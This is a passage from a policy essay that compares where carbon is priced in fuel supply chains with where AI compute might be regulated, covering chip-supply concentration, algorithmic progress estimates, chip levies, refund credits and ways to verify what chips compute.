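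There were also sounder reasons for regulating plants rather than fuel. The European system covers some pollution that does not come from fuel, such as nitrous oxide from making nitric acid and fluorinated gases from smelting aluminum, and a charge on fuel would miss it. Regulating plants also rewards firms for capturing their carbon, and Mansur saw this incentive as the main thing lost when the duty is placed early in the supply chain. Only four countries reported carbon capture and storage in their plants' permits in 2024, so this benefit is still small.

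The US acid rain program was an encouraging precedent for regulating power plants, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* warns that it had unusual advantages, including a small number of closely regulated plants and a simple way to cut emissions, the scrubber. Small freight companies and the owners of millions of buildings are much harder to bring into a permit market because they lack the money or staff to take part. Upstream regulation relieves them of the paperwork, though they still pay the higher fuel price.

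Most of the trouble with ETS2 has been over its price. It was due to start in 2027, but Clean Energy Wire reported that several governments feared it would sharply raise the cost of gasoline, gas and heating oil, especially for poor households in poorer member states, and agreed to delay it by a year. The EU has also set up a €65 billion fund to help vulnerable households and small businesses. If the permit price passes €45, adjusted for inflation, the EU may release extra permits to bring it down.

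The dispute continues. In November 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to the Commission's president to oppose any further delay, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026). Later that month eight countries warned that another postponement would prolong Europe's dependence on imported fossil fuels and endanger investment in clean technology, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026).

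This history weakens the argument that an upstream duty will be politically easier because voters do not see it. Fuel suppliers will do all the paperwork under ETS2, yet the political argument has been about drivers and tenants from the start. Part of the reason is simply that ETS2 covers transport and heating. A downstream system covering the same people would presumably have been even less popular, but Europe avoided that fight for two decades by regulating plants and leaving most drivers and tenants out.

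### A simulated comparison

Real carbon markets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the stage at which carbon is priced, so *Regulation at the source?* (Foramitti, Savin and van den Bergh, 2021) compares the stages in an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which each firm follows simple rules and reacts to what the others do. Thirty fuel suppliers sell to thirty manufacturers, which sell goods to consumers. The firms do not know future prices. They raise their profit margins when they gain customers, lower them when they lose customers, and adopt cleaner technology when it costs less than paying for fuel and emissions.

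The researchers tested a tax, tradable permits and a fixed quota for each firm. They applied each policy separately to suppliers and to manufacturers, and also included a case with no policy. To make the comparison fair, they set all six policies to reach the same emissions target. They ran the experiment 64,000 times, varying assumptions such as the cost of clean technology and how strongly consumers react to prices.

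When the policy covered every firm, the stage at which it applied made little difference to the price of goods or the amount produced, but it greatly affected the price of fuel. Upstream policies raised the fuel price, while downstream policies kept it near or below its original level because manufacturers needed less fuel.

That difference matters when the law does not cover every firm. In a second set of runs, the policy covered only 30% to 70% of the firms at the chosen stage. A downstream policy left fuel cheap for the manufacturers it did not cover, which encouraged them to burn more. This is called leakage, when a rule causes the activity it regulates to grow where the rule does not apply. An upstream policy raised the price of fuel for all manufacturers, and total emissions were slightly lower.

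The advantage is small, and it depends on how easily buyers can find other fuel. A study of Norway by Fæhn and colleagues, cited by Foramitti and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion because buyers could easily replace Norwegian fuel with fuel from elsewhere. Even in the simulation, policies with partial coverage reduced emissions mainly by driving the covered firms out of the market, and uncovered suppliers or manufacturers took over much of their business.

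The simulation also raises an old concern about mark-ups. Mansur had shown that a chain of monopolists would produce the same final price wherever the charge fell. But in the simulation, each firm added a percentage to its costs, so suppliers added a margin to an upstream carbon charge and manufacturers added another on top. An upstream tax could therefore reach the target at a lower rate, but it raised less revenue to return to consumers, who ended up somewhat worse off than under a downstream tax.

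Foramitti and colleagues did not fit their model to any country, and they present it as a way to find out how a policy might go wrong. The model leaves out carbon capture, which would favor a downstream rule, as well as evasion and supervision costs, which the diesel study suggests would favor an upstream one. It is therefore more useful for its result about fuel prices and leakage than for deciding which stage is best.

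### A uniform charge on a uniform product

A prime supplier who owes 20 cents on every gallon can comply without knowing who will burn the diesel, which is much of the reason collecting the tax early in the supply chain works. Where the diesel tax depended on the buyer, because heating fuel was exempt or a neighboring state charged less, prime suppliers and distributors had an opportunity to lie that retailers mostly lacked. States kept the problem manageable by giving refunds and, later, by requiring dye in untaxed fuel.

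ETS2 has a mild form of the same difficulty. A gas supplier needs permits for the gas it sells to households, but not for the gas it sells to a power plant that already holds permits under the original system. The supplier therefore has to know which kind of customer it is selling to, which it would not if it paid one charge on all its gas. If it misclassifies a customer, the government can correct the bill later. A corrected bill would not undo a sale that the law meant to prevent, but neither the diesel taxes nor these carbon markets required a supplier to refuse a sale.

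## Step one: count who would be regulated at each stage

Metcalf and Weisbach preferred regulating refineries to regulating cars because they counted both and found far fewer refineries. A similar count for AI favors an early duty less clearly, because there are few firms at both ends of the chain. At the early end, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, another makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three make the specialized memory. At the other end, Sastry and colleagues put the number of organizations developing frontier AI only in the tens, whereas hundreds of millions of people burn gasoline.

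### Four properties of compute

The argument for controlling AI early in its supply chain comes largely from Sastry and colleagues. They judged compute easier to govern than an AI developer's other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because of four properties.

A large AI supercomputer is detectable because it contains tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes and can fill a building the size of several football fields. Its owner also needs permits and a supply of electricity. However, an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found the building still wouldn't know which models run there.

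Compute is also excludable: whoever has the chips can stop other people from using them, if necessary by switching them off. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but has no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. Finally, few firms supply the chips, and competitors cannot enter the business quickly because the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

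The small number of suppliers is the only one of these properties that favors regulating chip factories in particular. The others apply at least as well to data centers. A satellite can spot a data center but not a chip in a shipping crate, and a data center's operator can cut off a customer at once. Sastry and colleagues recommend an "upstream" approach, by which they mean regulating AI's inputs as well as its uses. They add that a government could regulate much of the compute used for frontier AI through a relatively small number of data centers.

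### Firms, sites and shares

Most of the figures in the table below come from one research group, Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* uses mostly company accounts and press reports to estimate how many chips the main designers have sold. The true number could typically be higher or lower by a factor of about 1.5. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026.

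The table uses Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) for the parts that go into a chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* and *AI data centers* cover where the chips end up, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and *Data on AI Models* cover the developers.

| Stage | Firms and sites | Share of AI compute | Host countries | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography tools | 1 firm: ASML | Nearly all new chips outside China | 1: the Netherlands | OECD, 2025 |
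| Fabs | 1 dominant firm, TSMC, with a small number of plants | 99% of AI processors | Mainly Taiwan | OECD, for 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all new chips outside China | 2: South Korea and the United States | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | 1 dominant firm: TSMC | Most leading chips | Mainly Taiwan | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Chip designers | 6 large firms: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon | The large majority | 2: the United States and China | Epoch AI, 2026 |
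| Large data centers | 99 sites in November | 44% in September, when the count was 86 sites | At least 3: the United States, China and Malaysia | Epoch AI, September and November 2026 |
| Largest chip owners | 5 firms: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | 1: the United States | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
| Developers with runs above 10^25 operations | Tens of firms at most, with more than 30 models | About 30% for five leading labs | Mainly the United States and China | Epoch AI, June 2025; Epoch AI, December 2025 |
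| China's own chain | 2 main designers: Huawei and Cambricon | Less than 10% since 2022 | 1: China | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The table lists companies by the country of their headquarters. The 99% for fabs is TSMC's own figure, and it predates much of China's recent expansion. The factory rows cover new chips, while the data center and owner rows cover chips that companies already have.

Of the factory outputs, packages and memory are better to count than wafers, because the four main American chip designers take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging and nearly all high-bandwidth memory, but only about 11% of leading-edge wafers.

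The data center count is the least complete. If the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September count held 44% of the world's AI compute, and the remaining sites were just as large, about 195 sites would hold all of it. The total is probably higher, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and the rest are probably smaller. Some large sites are also missing. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

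Counting sites understates how concentrated ownership is. The five largest owners increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owns the most, with about 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of that is on chips it designed itself. Adding up the table's rows would therefore count Google more than once.

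Smaller owners still buy a great deal. Nvidia's data center business sold $107.6 billion of equipment in one quarter of 2026. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that $47.5 billion of that went to buyers other than the giant cloud companies, mainly younger cloud companies and AI labs. A rule that covered only the five largest owners would miss these purchases.

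The companies that use AI compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or roughly 30% of the world's compute five months later. Much of this compute was not for training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A duty on the largest training runs would therefore apply to a small fraction of the world's AI compute.

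### China's separate chain

Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips. According to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), the Chinese company SMIC makes one of the leading models, the Ascend 910C. SMIC works without EUV machines and uses an older process than the one used for Nvidia's current chips. A duty on ASML's EUV sales or on TSMC's fabs would not cover these chips.

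Estimates of China's output are rough. CEPA, a policy research group, cites Jeffrey Kessler, an American official who said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler ran the agency that enforces export controls, so he had an interest in showing that they worked. For 2026, Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of the 910C alone. Counting each as a full H100 would give 600,000 H100-equivalents, though Hart puts the 910C at 60–70% of an H100's performance on one common kind of work. By comparison, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

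Huawei admits that it cannot keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Within China, however, domestic chips are quickly replacing foreign ones. The OECD estimates that Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market in 2025 and Nvidia had 54%. By June 2026, Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to supply nearly all of the domestic market.

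The Chinese supply chain used to be less separate. In December 2024, just before new American export controls, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. The controls then closed that market, so a duty on the three big memory makers would now cover little of what China produces. China's chain also has few firms, so the Chinese government could easily supervise it, but for other governments it is mainly a source of leakage.

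### Few firms at both ends

By Mansur's figures, the United States had about 1.6 million vehicles for every refinery. Frontier AI has far fewer companies downstream for each chip factory, so moving the legal duty to the factories would reduce the number of regulated parties much less.

Suppose a team of resident inspectors costs $10 million a year at each large data center. Supervising 200 sites would cost $2 billion a year, less than Nvidia's data center business sells in two days. Regulating TSMC instead would save most of that, but the saving is small compared with the value of the industry and far below the nearly $25 billion a year in the gasoline example.

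Coal is a closer comparison. Mines were about as numerous as coal-fired generating units, and Metcalf and Weisbach chose mines partly for their better coverage. Coverage is also the better argument for regulating chip factories, because one company makes nearly all new AI chips, while the 86 largest known data centers held less than half of the chips in use.

With so few firms, one could dominate the permit market, a problem that carbon regulators did not face. The largest buyer in Cramton and Kerr's upstream carbon market would have needed only 5.6% of the permits. At the fab stage, TSMC would need nearly all the permits and would have almost nobody to trade with. Nvidia would dominate a market among chip designers, since the OECD puts its share of the graphics processors used for AI at over 80%. If a government placed the duty this early, a tax or a fixed limit on output would work better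 than tradable permits.

The early stages are also harder for any one legislature to reach. Metcalf and Weisbach counted firms in a single country, all of which Congress could have regulated. In the AI supply chain, the main toolmaker is in the Netherlands, the main fabs are in Taiwan, and two of the three memory makers are in South Korea. But 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A law that applied only to American data centers could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips without another government's help, although it would have to cover many smaller sites as well as the large ones.

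### Small clusters and inference

All of this assumes that dangerous work needs a large data center. If it needs only a small cluster (a group of connected chips that work as one system), a government may have far more places to supervise. A simple division gives the upper limit:

largest possible number of clusters = world AI compute / smallest cluster that can do the work

*The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. If each processor is one H100, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents could form at most 200 clusters of 100,000, or 2,000 clusters of 10,000. They could form 2.5 million clusters of eight, the number in a standard Nvidia server. The real numbers are much lower because companies keep most of their chips together in large data centers. Some models also need more than one server.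 Sastry and colleagues suggested that running a single copy takes a few dozen chips, which would still allow more than half a million clusters.

With that many sites to supervise, putting the duty on factories starts to save a lot of money. Even at only $10,000 a year each, supervising 2.5 million small clusters would cost $25 billion, the same as for the vehicles in the gasoline example.

Training could also spread to smaller clusters as better algorithms reduce the compute it requires. The lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 processors today would take about 1,100 in two years. The upper limit on the number of clusters would rise from 2,000 to 18,000, even if nobody made another chip.

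For inference, the number depends on who is running the model. A company that serves a popular model to the public needs thousands of chips, so inspectors of large data centers would still find it. They would probably miss someone running a few copies of a dangerous model on a single server, whether that person had stolen the model or downloaded it after its developer published it. A limit on chip production would not stop that person either if the server was already in use, but it would keep down the number of servers that could do the same work.

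### The count for each aim

A government can raise revenue from very few taxpayers. A 1% tax on Nvidia's data center sales would raise more than $1 billion a quarter from one company, if sales held up. The tax base is smaller farther upstream. According to Epoch AI, the components in the four main American designers' chips were worth $52 billion in all of 2025, about half of what Nvidia's data center business now sells in a quarter. A tax on components would need a much higher rate to raise the same amount.

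Slowing the growth of total compute requires nearly complete coverage, which is easiest to achieve at the early stages. TSMC and SMIC together make most of the world's new AI chips, and adding the few other companies with advanced fabs, such as Samsung and Intel, would cover most of the rest. To achieve the same coverage through data centers, a government would have to find and regulate many smaller sites as well as the largest ones.

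If the aim is to deny chips to certain buyers, the count has to include server makers, resellers and cloud companies as well as chip designers. Six designers account for most AI chips, but the other firms pass the chips on or rent them out, and each has its own customers to check, so the number of manufacturers is a poor measure of the work involved.

A government that wants to stop particular training runs would need to count the developers able to carry them out. When Epoch AI searched for models above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, it looked most closely at seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Regulating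 these developers directly would take little more staff than regulating the chip factories.

A lower threshold would change that. Epoch AI's broader category of large-scale models includes 45 from the European Union and 41 from the United Kingdom, so a law that covered them all would bind more developers in more countries. Even if the threshold stays at 10^25, it will cover more models each year as training runs grow. More than 30 known models had passed it by June 2025, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

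## Step two: test whether chips predict harm as fuel predicts emissions

A tax on fuel can stand in for a tax on emissions because a given amount of fuel releases nearly the same amount of carbon wherever it burns. Emissions vary little even among the four grades of coal in the United States. According to Metcalf and Weisbach, the dirtiest grade releases 103.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units of heat and the cleanest releases 93.5, a difference of about 11%. A government can account for this by taxing each grade at its own rate.

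No government could draw up a similar list of rates for AI chips, because the same chip can be used in a single day to answer customers' questions, model proteins and help train a prohibited system.

### Harm depends on use

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between two rival countries. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. All three activities use the same chips, but their effects on danger differ. Capability research raises the monthly chance of a catastrophe, while a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the danger of every later model by almost two thirds.

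Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario and did not measure them. But whatever the real numbers are, burning a gallon of gasoline always adds carbon to the air, whereas an hour of computing can increase the danger from AI, leave it unchanged or reduce it.

Knowing roughly what a chip is doing may not show whether its use is harmful either. A laboratory that models proteins could be designing a medicine or a biological weapon. If very dangerous models existed, *The Closing Window* would have inspectors try to detect biological weapon design, among other uses.

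### Better algorithms

The carbon in a ton of coal does not change, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and prepare better training data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, and they disagree widely about its speed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes a study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

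Other estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a 1.6-fold fall each year, based on a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that set new records for reaching a given ability with the least computing. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

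Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the published estimates and finds that their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The last column of the table shows how much these differences matter. For a training run that needs 100,000 chips today, it gives the number that would achieve the same result in two years if each trend continued.

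| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | A small model trained on fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | 39,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, cited by Tadepalli | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 14,000 |
| Epoch AI | A best guess that covers all stages of training | 10-fold | 1,000 |
| MIRI | The most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 28 to 390 |

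The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The contest fixes the training data, so it leaves out gains from better data. When Gundlach adds a rough allowance for those gains, the estimate rises to about 2.2-fold a year. MIRI's figure includes the later stages of training, which the older studies mostly miss, but it depends on fitting a trend line to a few record-setting models. Epoch AI warns that this method is noisy and has occasionally produced implausible figures such as 30,000-fold a year.

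Some of the fastest gains come from distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train. The larger model must be trained first, so distillation helps followers more than leaders. This limit does little to help regulators, because followers are more numerous and harder to find.

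A carbon tax office can look up the carbon content of coal once and use the figure for decades. A regulator who limits training runs by size would have to keep lowering the limit, without knowing whether to cut it by a third or by more than nine tenths each year.

### Training compared with running a model

Most of the computing for a frontier model is needed only once, during training, so a model trained on tens of thousands of processors can run on a few. A driver has to buy more gasoline to emit more carbon, and the refinery pays tax on every gallon, but the owner of a trained model can copy it almost for free.

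The copies are also easy to hide. *The Closing Window* says the weights of the leading open models, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model might never be able to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. This is why *The Closing Window* considers it far easier to prevent the training of such a model than to contain it afterward.

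Running models also takes less computing over time. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls 3.2-fold each year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Developers can also use more computing in training to reduce the amount needed for inference. Tadepalli cites another estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training can cut inference computing to about a tenth.

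The number of chips still matters for some kinds of inference. Many models give better answers when they run for longer, and if a model becomes dangerous only after running for a very long time, its owner may need a large cluster. A company that wanted thousands of copies of a model to do AI research would also need many chips. So the number of chips limits how much a model can do, but a small cluster may be enough for someone who needs to use a dangerous model only a few times.

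### What a levy on chips would do

A tax on a harmful activity works best when it matches the harm. Suppose one hour of computing in every hundred does $1,000 of damage and the other 99 do none. The average damage is $10 an hour, so a government might charge $10 for every hour, or add the equivalent to the price of each chip. Harmless users would pay for damage they did not do, and the harmful user would pay only 1% of the damage they caused.

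The levy would also deter the wrong people. A university laboratory that gains $5 from an hour of protein modeling, after paying for the computing, would stop, while a developer that expected to gain $200 an hour from a prohibited system would pay the $10 levy and continue. Because the levy costs the same whatever the chip is doing, it gives developers no reason to switch from a dangerous use to a safe one. A developer that moved half its chips from capability research to safety research would still owe the same levy.

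Williams also points out that users charged for an input may find ways to buy less of it without doing less harm. For AI, the obvious way is to develop better algorithms. A levy on chips would make savings in computing more valuable, encouraging research that lets smaller clusters train more capable models. The size of this effect is unknown, and AI companies already have strong reasons to economize on computing. But the effect works against the levy's purpose, whereas a driver who responds to a gasoline tax by buying a more efficient car furthers the tax's purpose.

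### How far total compute limits the most capable systems

A levy or limit on chips can still make sense for a government that wants to slow AI progress as a whole, because the most capable systems need enormous amounts of computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10^26 operations per run.

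Growth in training compute appears to explain roughly half of recent progress. One measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. Tadepalli uses a calculation that attributes 46% of the growth in that length to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. Two other methods put the contribution of algorithms at 52% and 40%. If these figures are right, a government that stopped all growth in training compute would remove the source of about half the improvement.

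It might remove more than that, because some algorithms help only those who have a lot of computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), of which Gundlach is an author, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in larger runs of 3 × 10^16.

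*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Close to 90% of that gain, measured logarithmically, came from changes that help more in larger training runs. For runs of only 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade may have been about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. If the same pattern holds today, a developer who can get only a small cluster misses most of the benefit of better algorithms, and a limit on computing would also slow algorithmic progress.

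Some evidence also counts against this view. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the results for large models depend on extrapolating a trend by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI notes that models improved a good deal in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. In Gundlach's contest, the gains were about as large for small models as for somewhat bigger ones.

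Tadepalli goes further and asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations, which drew their assumptions from the range of published estimates, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also counts only the chips that run automated researchers. It leaves out the chips needed to run experiments and train new models, and a limit on chips would most likely slow progress by making those scarce.

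Gan's model gives a different reason to care about total computing. During the pause, neither country may improve its models, but both keep adding chips, and the number of chips doubles every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement. Two years later, it would need less than six, because it could use its new chips for the forbidden research. A limit on total computing would give the other country more time to notice and respond, even if every chip was doing harmless work until the breach.

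The evidence therefore supports a limited argument for controlling the total. Fewer chips would probably delay the first system with a new ability, and would give governments more warning of a secret program. But they would not keep that ability scarce for long, because the amount of computing needed to reproduce it would continue to fall.

### Credits for fuel that nobody burns

Carbon taxes have a small version of the same problem, because some fossil fuel never reaches the air as carbon dioxide. Metcalf and Weisbach considered either leaving such fuel out of the tax or taxing all fuel early and giving a credit to whoever showed that the carbon had stayed out of the atmosphere. They preferred the credit because they thought it would be easier to administer.

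One analysis worked out how much carbon the main non-fuel uses of fossil fuels released and how much they stored in 2006. These uses include feedstocks, which are fuels that factories use as raw material, for example to make plastics.

| Use | Share stored | Stored (million tons of CO2) | Released (million tons of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 100% | 93 | 0 |
| Feedstocks | 62% | 132 | 83 |
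| Lubricants and waxes | 13% | 3 | 20 |
| Other | 25% | 12 | 35 |
| All non-fuel uses | 63% | 240 | 138 |

Asphalt is the easiest case because it stores all its carbon, so a road builder could claim a full credit based on the amount bought. Feedstocks are harder because some of their carbon escapes. The government's emissions inventory assumed that 62% of the carbon in every feedstock stayed in the product, so Metcalf and Weisbach suggested a credit of 62% of the tax, with officials updating the percentage from time to time. Some factories would receive too much and others too little, but the average credit would be about right. Metcalf and Weisbach thought credits for lubricants and waxes might not be worth the trouble.

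A power plant that captured its carbon and stored it underground would also earn a credit. The plant might owe no carbon tax, since a mine would have paid the tax on the coal it burned. Metcalf and Weisbach would therefore let the plant sell its credit to a company that did owe tax.

Credits are useful because they give people a reason to provide evidence. The refund that Metcalf and Weisbach proposed for refrigerant, for example, would lead scrapyards to save the gas and report it, so inspectors would not have to look for leaks. Likewise, a levy on AI chips with a refund for harmless computing would require owners seeking the refund to prove what their chips had been used for.

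### When the firm knows more than the regulator

Proof is much harder when the credit depends on what a firm would otherwise have done. The government then has to estimate how much the firm would have emitted without the credit, while the firm knows the true figure. Mansur shows that, under these conditions, credits can raise both the cost of cutting emissions and the emissions themselves.

Suppose the carbon price is $50 a ton and a plant would emit 100 tons if it did nothing. Equipment costing $3,000 would cut its emissions to 60 tons. That 40-ton cut is worth $2,000 to society, so the equipment is a poor investment. But the government wrongly believes that the plant would have emitted 140 tons, so it awards credits for 80 tons, which are worth $4,000. The plant therefore makes $1,000 by buying the equipment.

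Society has now spent $3,000 to avoid $2,000 of damage. The plant can also sell its 80 credits to other firms, which may then emit 80 tons more. Since the plant reduced its own emissions by only 40 tons, total emissions rise by 40. In Mansur's terms, the bad projects are those for which

carbon price × credited reduction > cost of the project > carbon price × actual reduction

The opposite error does less harm. If the government believed the plant would have emitted only 70 tons, the plant might not apply for credits even if it could cut emissions cheaply. Society would lose that cheap reduction, but a fuel tax without credits would not have achieved it either.

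Estimates that are accurate on average do not solve the problem, because firms choose whether to take part. Firms whose emissions the government has overestimated will apply, and those whose emissions it has underestimated will tend to stay away. Williams adds that a tax or permit system, like credits, will work badly if it depends on emissions the government cannot measure. So a government cannot avoid the problem just by dropping refunds and regulating AI developers directly.

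The government could sometimes refund the tax on harmless computing without guessing what a developer would otherwise have done. But it would have to know what the chips did, and the developer would again know more. A developer that could pass off a prohibited training run as customer service would have reason to claim a refund. Meanwhile, an honest drug company with harmless but secret research might pay the tax rather than show inspectors its work.

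### Red dye for untaxed diesel

The American government faced a similar problem with diesel. Trucks on public roads had to use taxed diesel, while heating oil, which is chemically almost the same, was untaxed. Once the fuel had left the depot, inspectors could not tell whether a truck was burning untaxed oil. In October 1993 the government began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel, so that inspectors could detect cheating by looking at the fuel in a truck's tank.

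Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose by 26% after the change and sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. The effect was larger in states with higher taxes, where cheating had been more profitable. Before the dye, heating oil sales also responded less to the weather than one would expect if people bought all of it to heat buildings.

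According to *Tax Administration*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, diesel tax revenue rose by about $1.2 billion from 1993 to 1994, not counting an increase in the tax rate, and better compliance accounted for $600 million to $700 million of that. The dye was probably not the only cause. *Revenue Impact of Diesel Fuel Dyeing* explains that the same law moved the duty to pay from distributors to terminals in January 1994, only three months after the dye was introduced, so yearly totals can't be used to separate the effects of the two changes.

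Enforcement was still needed after dye was introduced. In January 1995 inspectors checked more than 16,000 trucks in 21 states for red fuel and proposed over $200,000 in penalties, according to the *Motor Fuel Tax Evasion Summary*. Some cheats also changed their methods. An earlier version of Marion and Muehlegger's study found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which were undyed and could replace diesel, rose after 1993. GAO reported several fuel tax refund frauds, and the tax authority did not know how widespread they were.

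Even so, the dye was a cheap solution to a hard problem. Companies added it at the depot, before the fuel went to thousands of users, and it stayed in the fuel. An inspector who saw red fuel in a truck could also tell that the owner had avoided the tax without learning anything about the owner's customers or business plans. The method worked because the forbidden use, driving on a highway, was easy to distinguish from a permitted use such as heating a house. But a data center training a prohibited model may look much the same from outside as one serving customers.

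### Chips that prove what they are running

For AI, the equivalent of the dye would be a way for a chip or data center to prove what it is computing without revealing the owner's secrets. The table compares approaches that *The Closing Window* discusses, ranging from selective monitoring, which would preserve most of the chips' value, to switching the chips off.

| Approach | What the inspector learns | What the owner can still do | Main weakness |
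|---|---|---|---|
| Telling training from inference | Which kind of work is under way | Run existing models and train small or narrow ones | New methods may blur the line between the two |
| Detecting prohibited work | Whether a task is of a forbidden type | Everything else | Harmful work may resemble harmless work |
| Proving that only approved models run | Which model is in use | Use any approved model | A user may still misuse an approved model |
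| Full disclosure | Every task on the chips | Anything the law allows | Exposes commercial and military secrets |
| Switching chips off | Whether the chips have power | Nothing | Gives up all the benefits of the chips |

A refund would need one of the first three, because few companies would show the government everything they compute to save tax, and a chip that is switched off does no useful work. None of the three is ready for a national tax or a treaty. The tools for telling training from inference are still prototypes and demonstrations. *The Closing Window* cites three research papers from 2025 on detecting prohibited work and proving that only approved models run, but no system in regular use. Full disclosure and switching chips off depend less on new technology, but a government would probably use them only in an emergency or under a strict treaty.

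The tools would also have to work against owners who tried to defeat them. *The Closing Window* adds that governments may abandon a monitoring system if they merely suspect a rival has found a way around it. A tax office can tolerate more failure, because it loses only a little revenue if one refund claim in fifty is false. With a similar failure rate, a treaty partner might miss its only warning of a secret training run.

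The cost of monitoring matters as well as its accuracy. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain their agreement for about 19 months. As computing grows, each needs more monitoring to deter the other from cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. The scenario is invented, but the results suggest that cheap proof of use would be valuable even to governments that never offered a refund.

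### When most uses are harmless

Credits suit carbon partly because they would be rare. The 240 million tons of stored carbon in Metcalf and Weisbach's table equal only about 3.5% of American emissions in 2006. The government could keep nearly all the tax it collected and focus on a small number of claims, mostly for asphalt and feedstocks.

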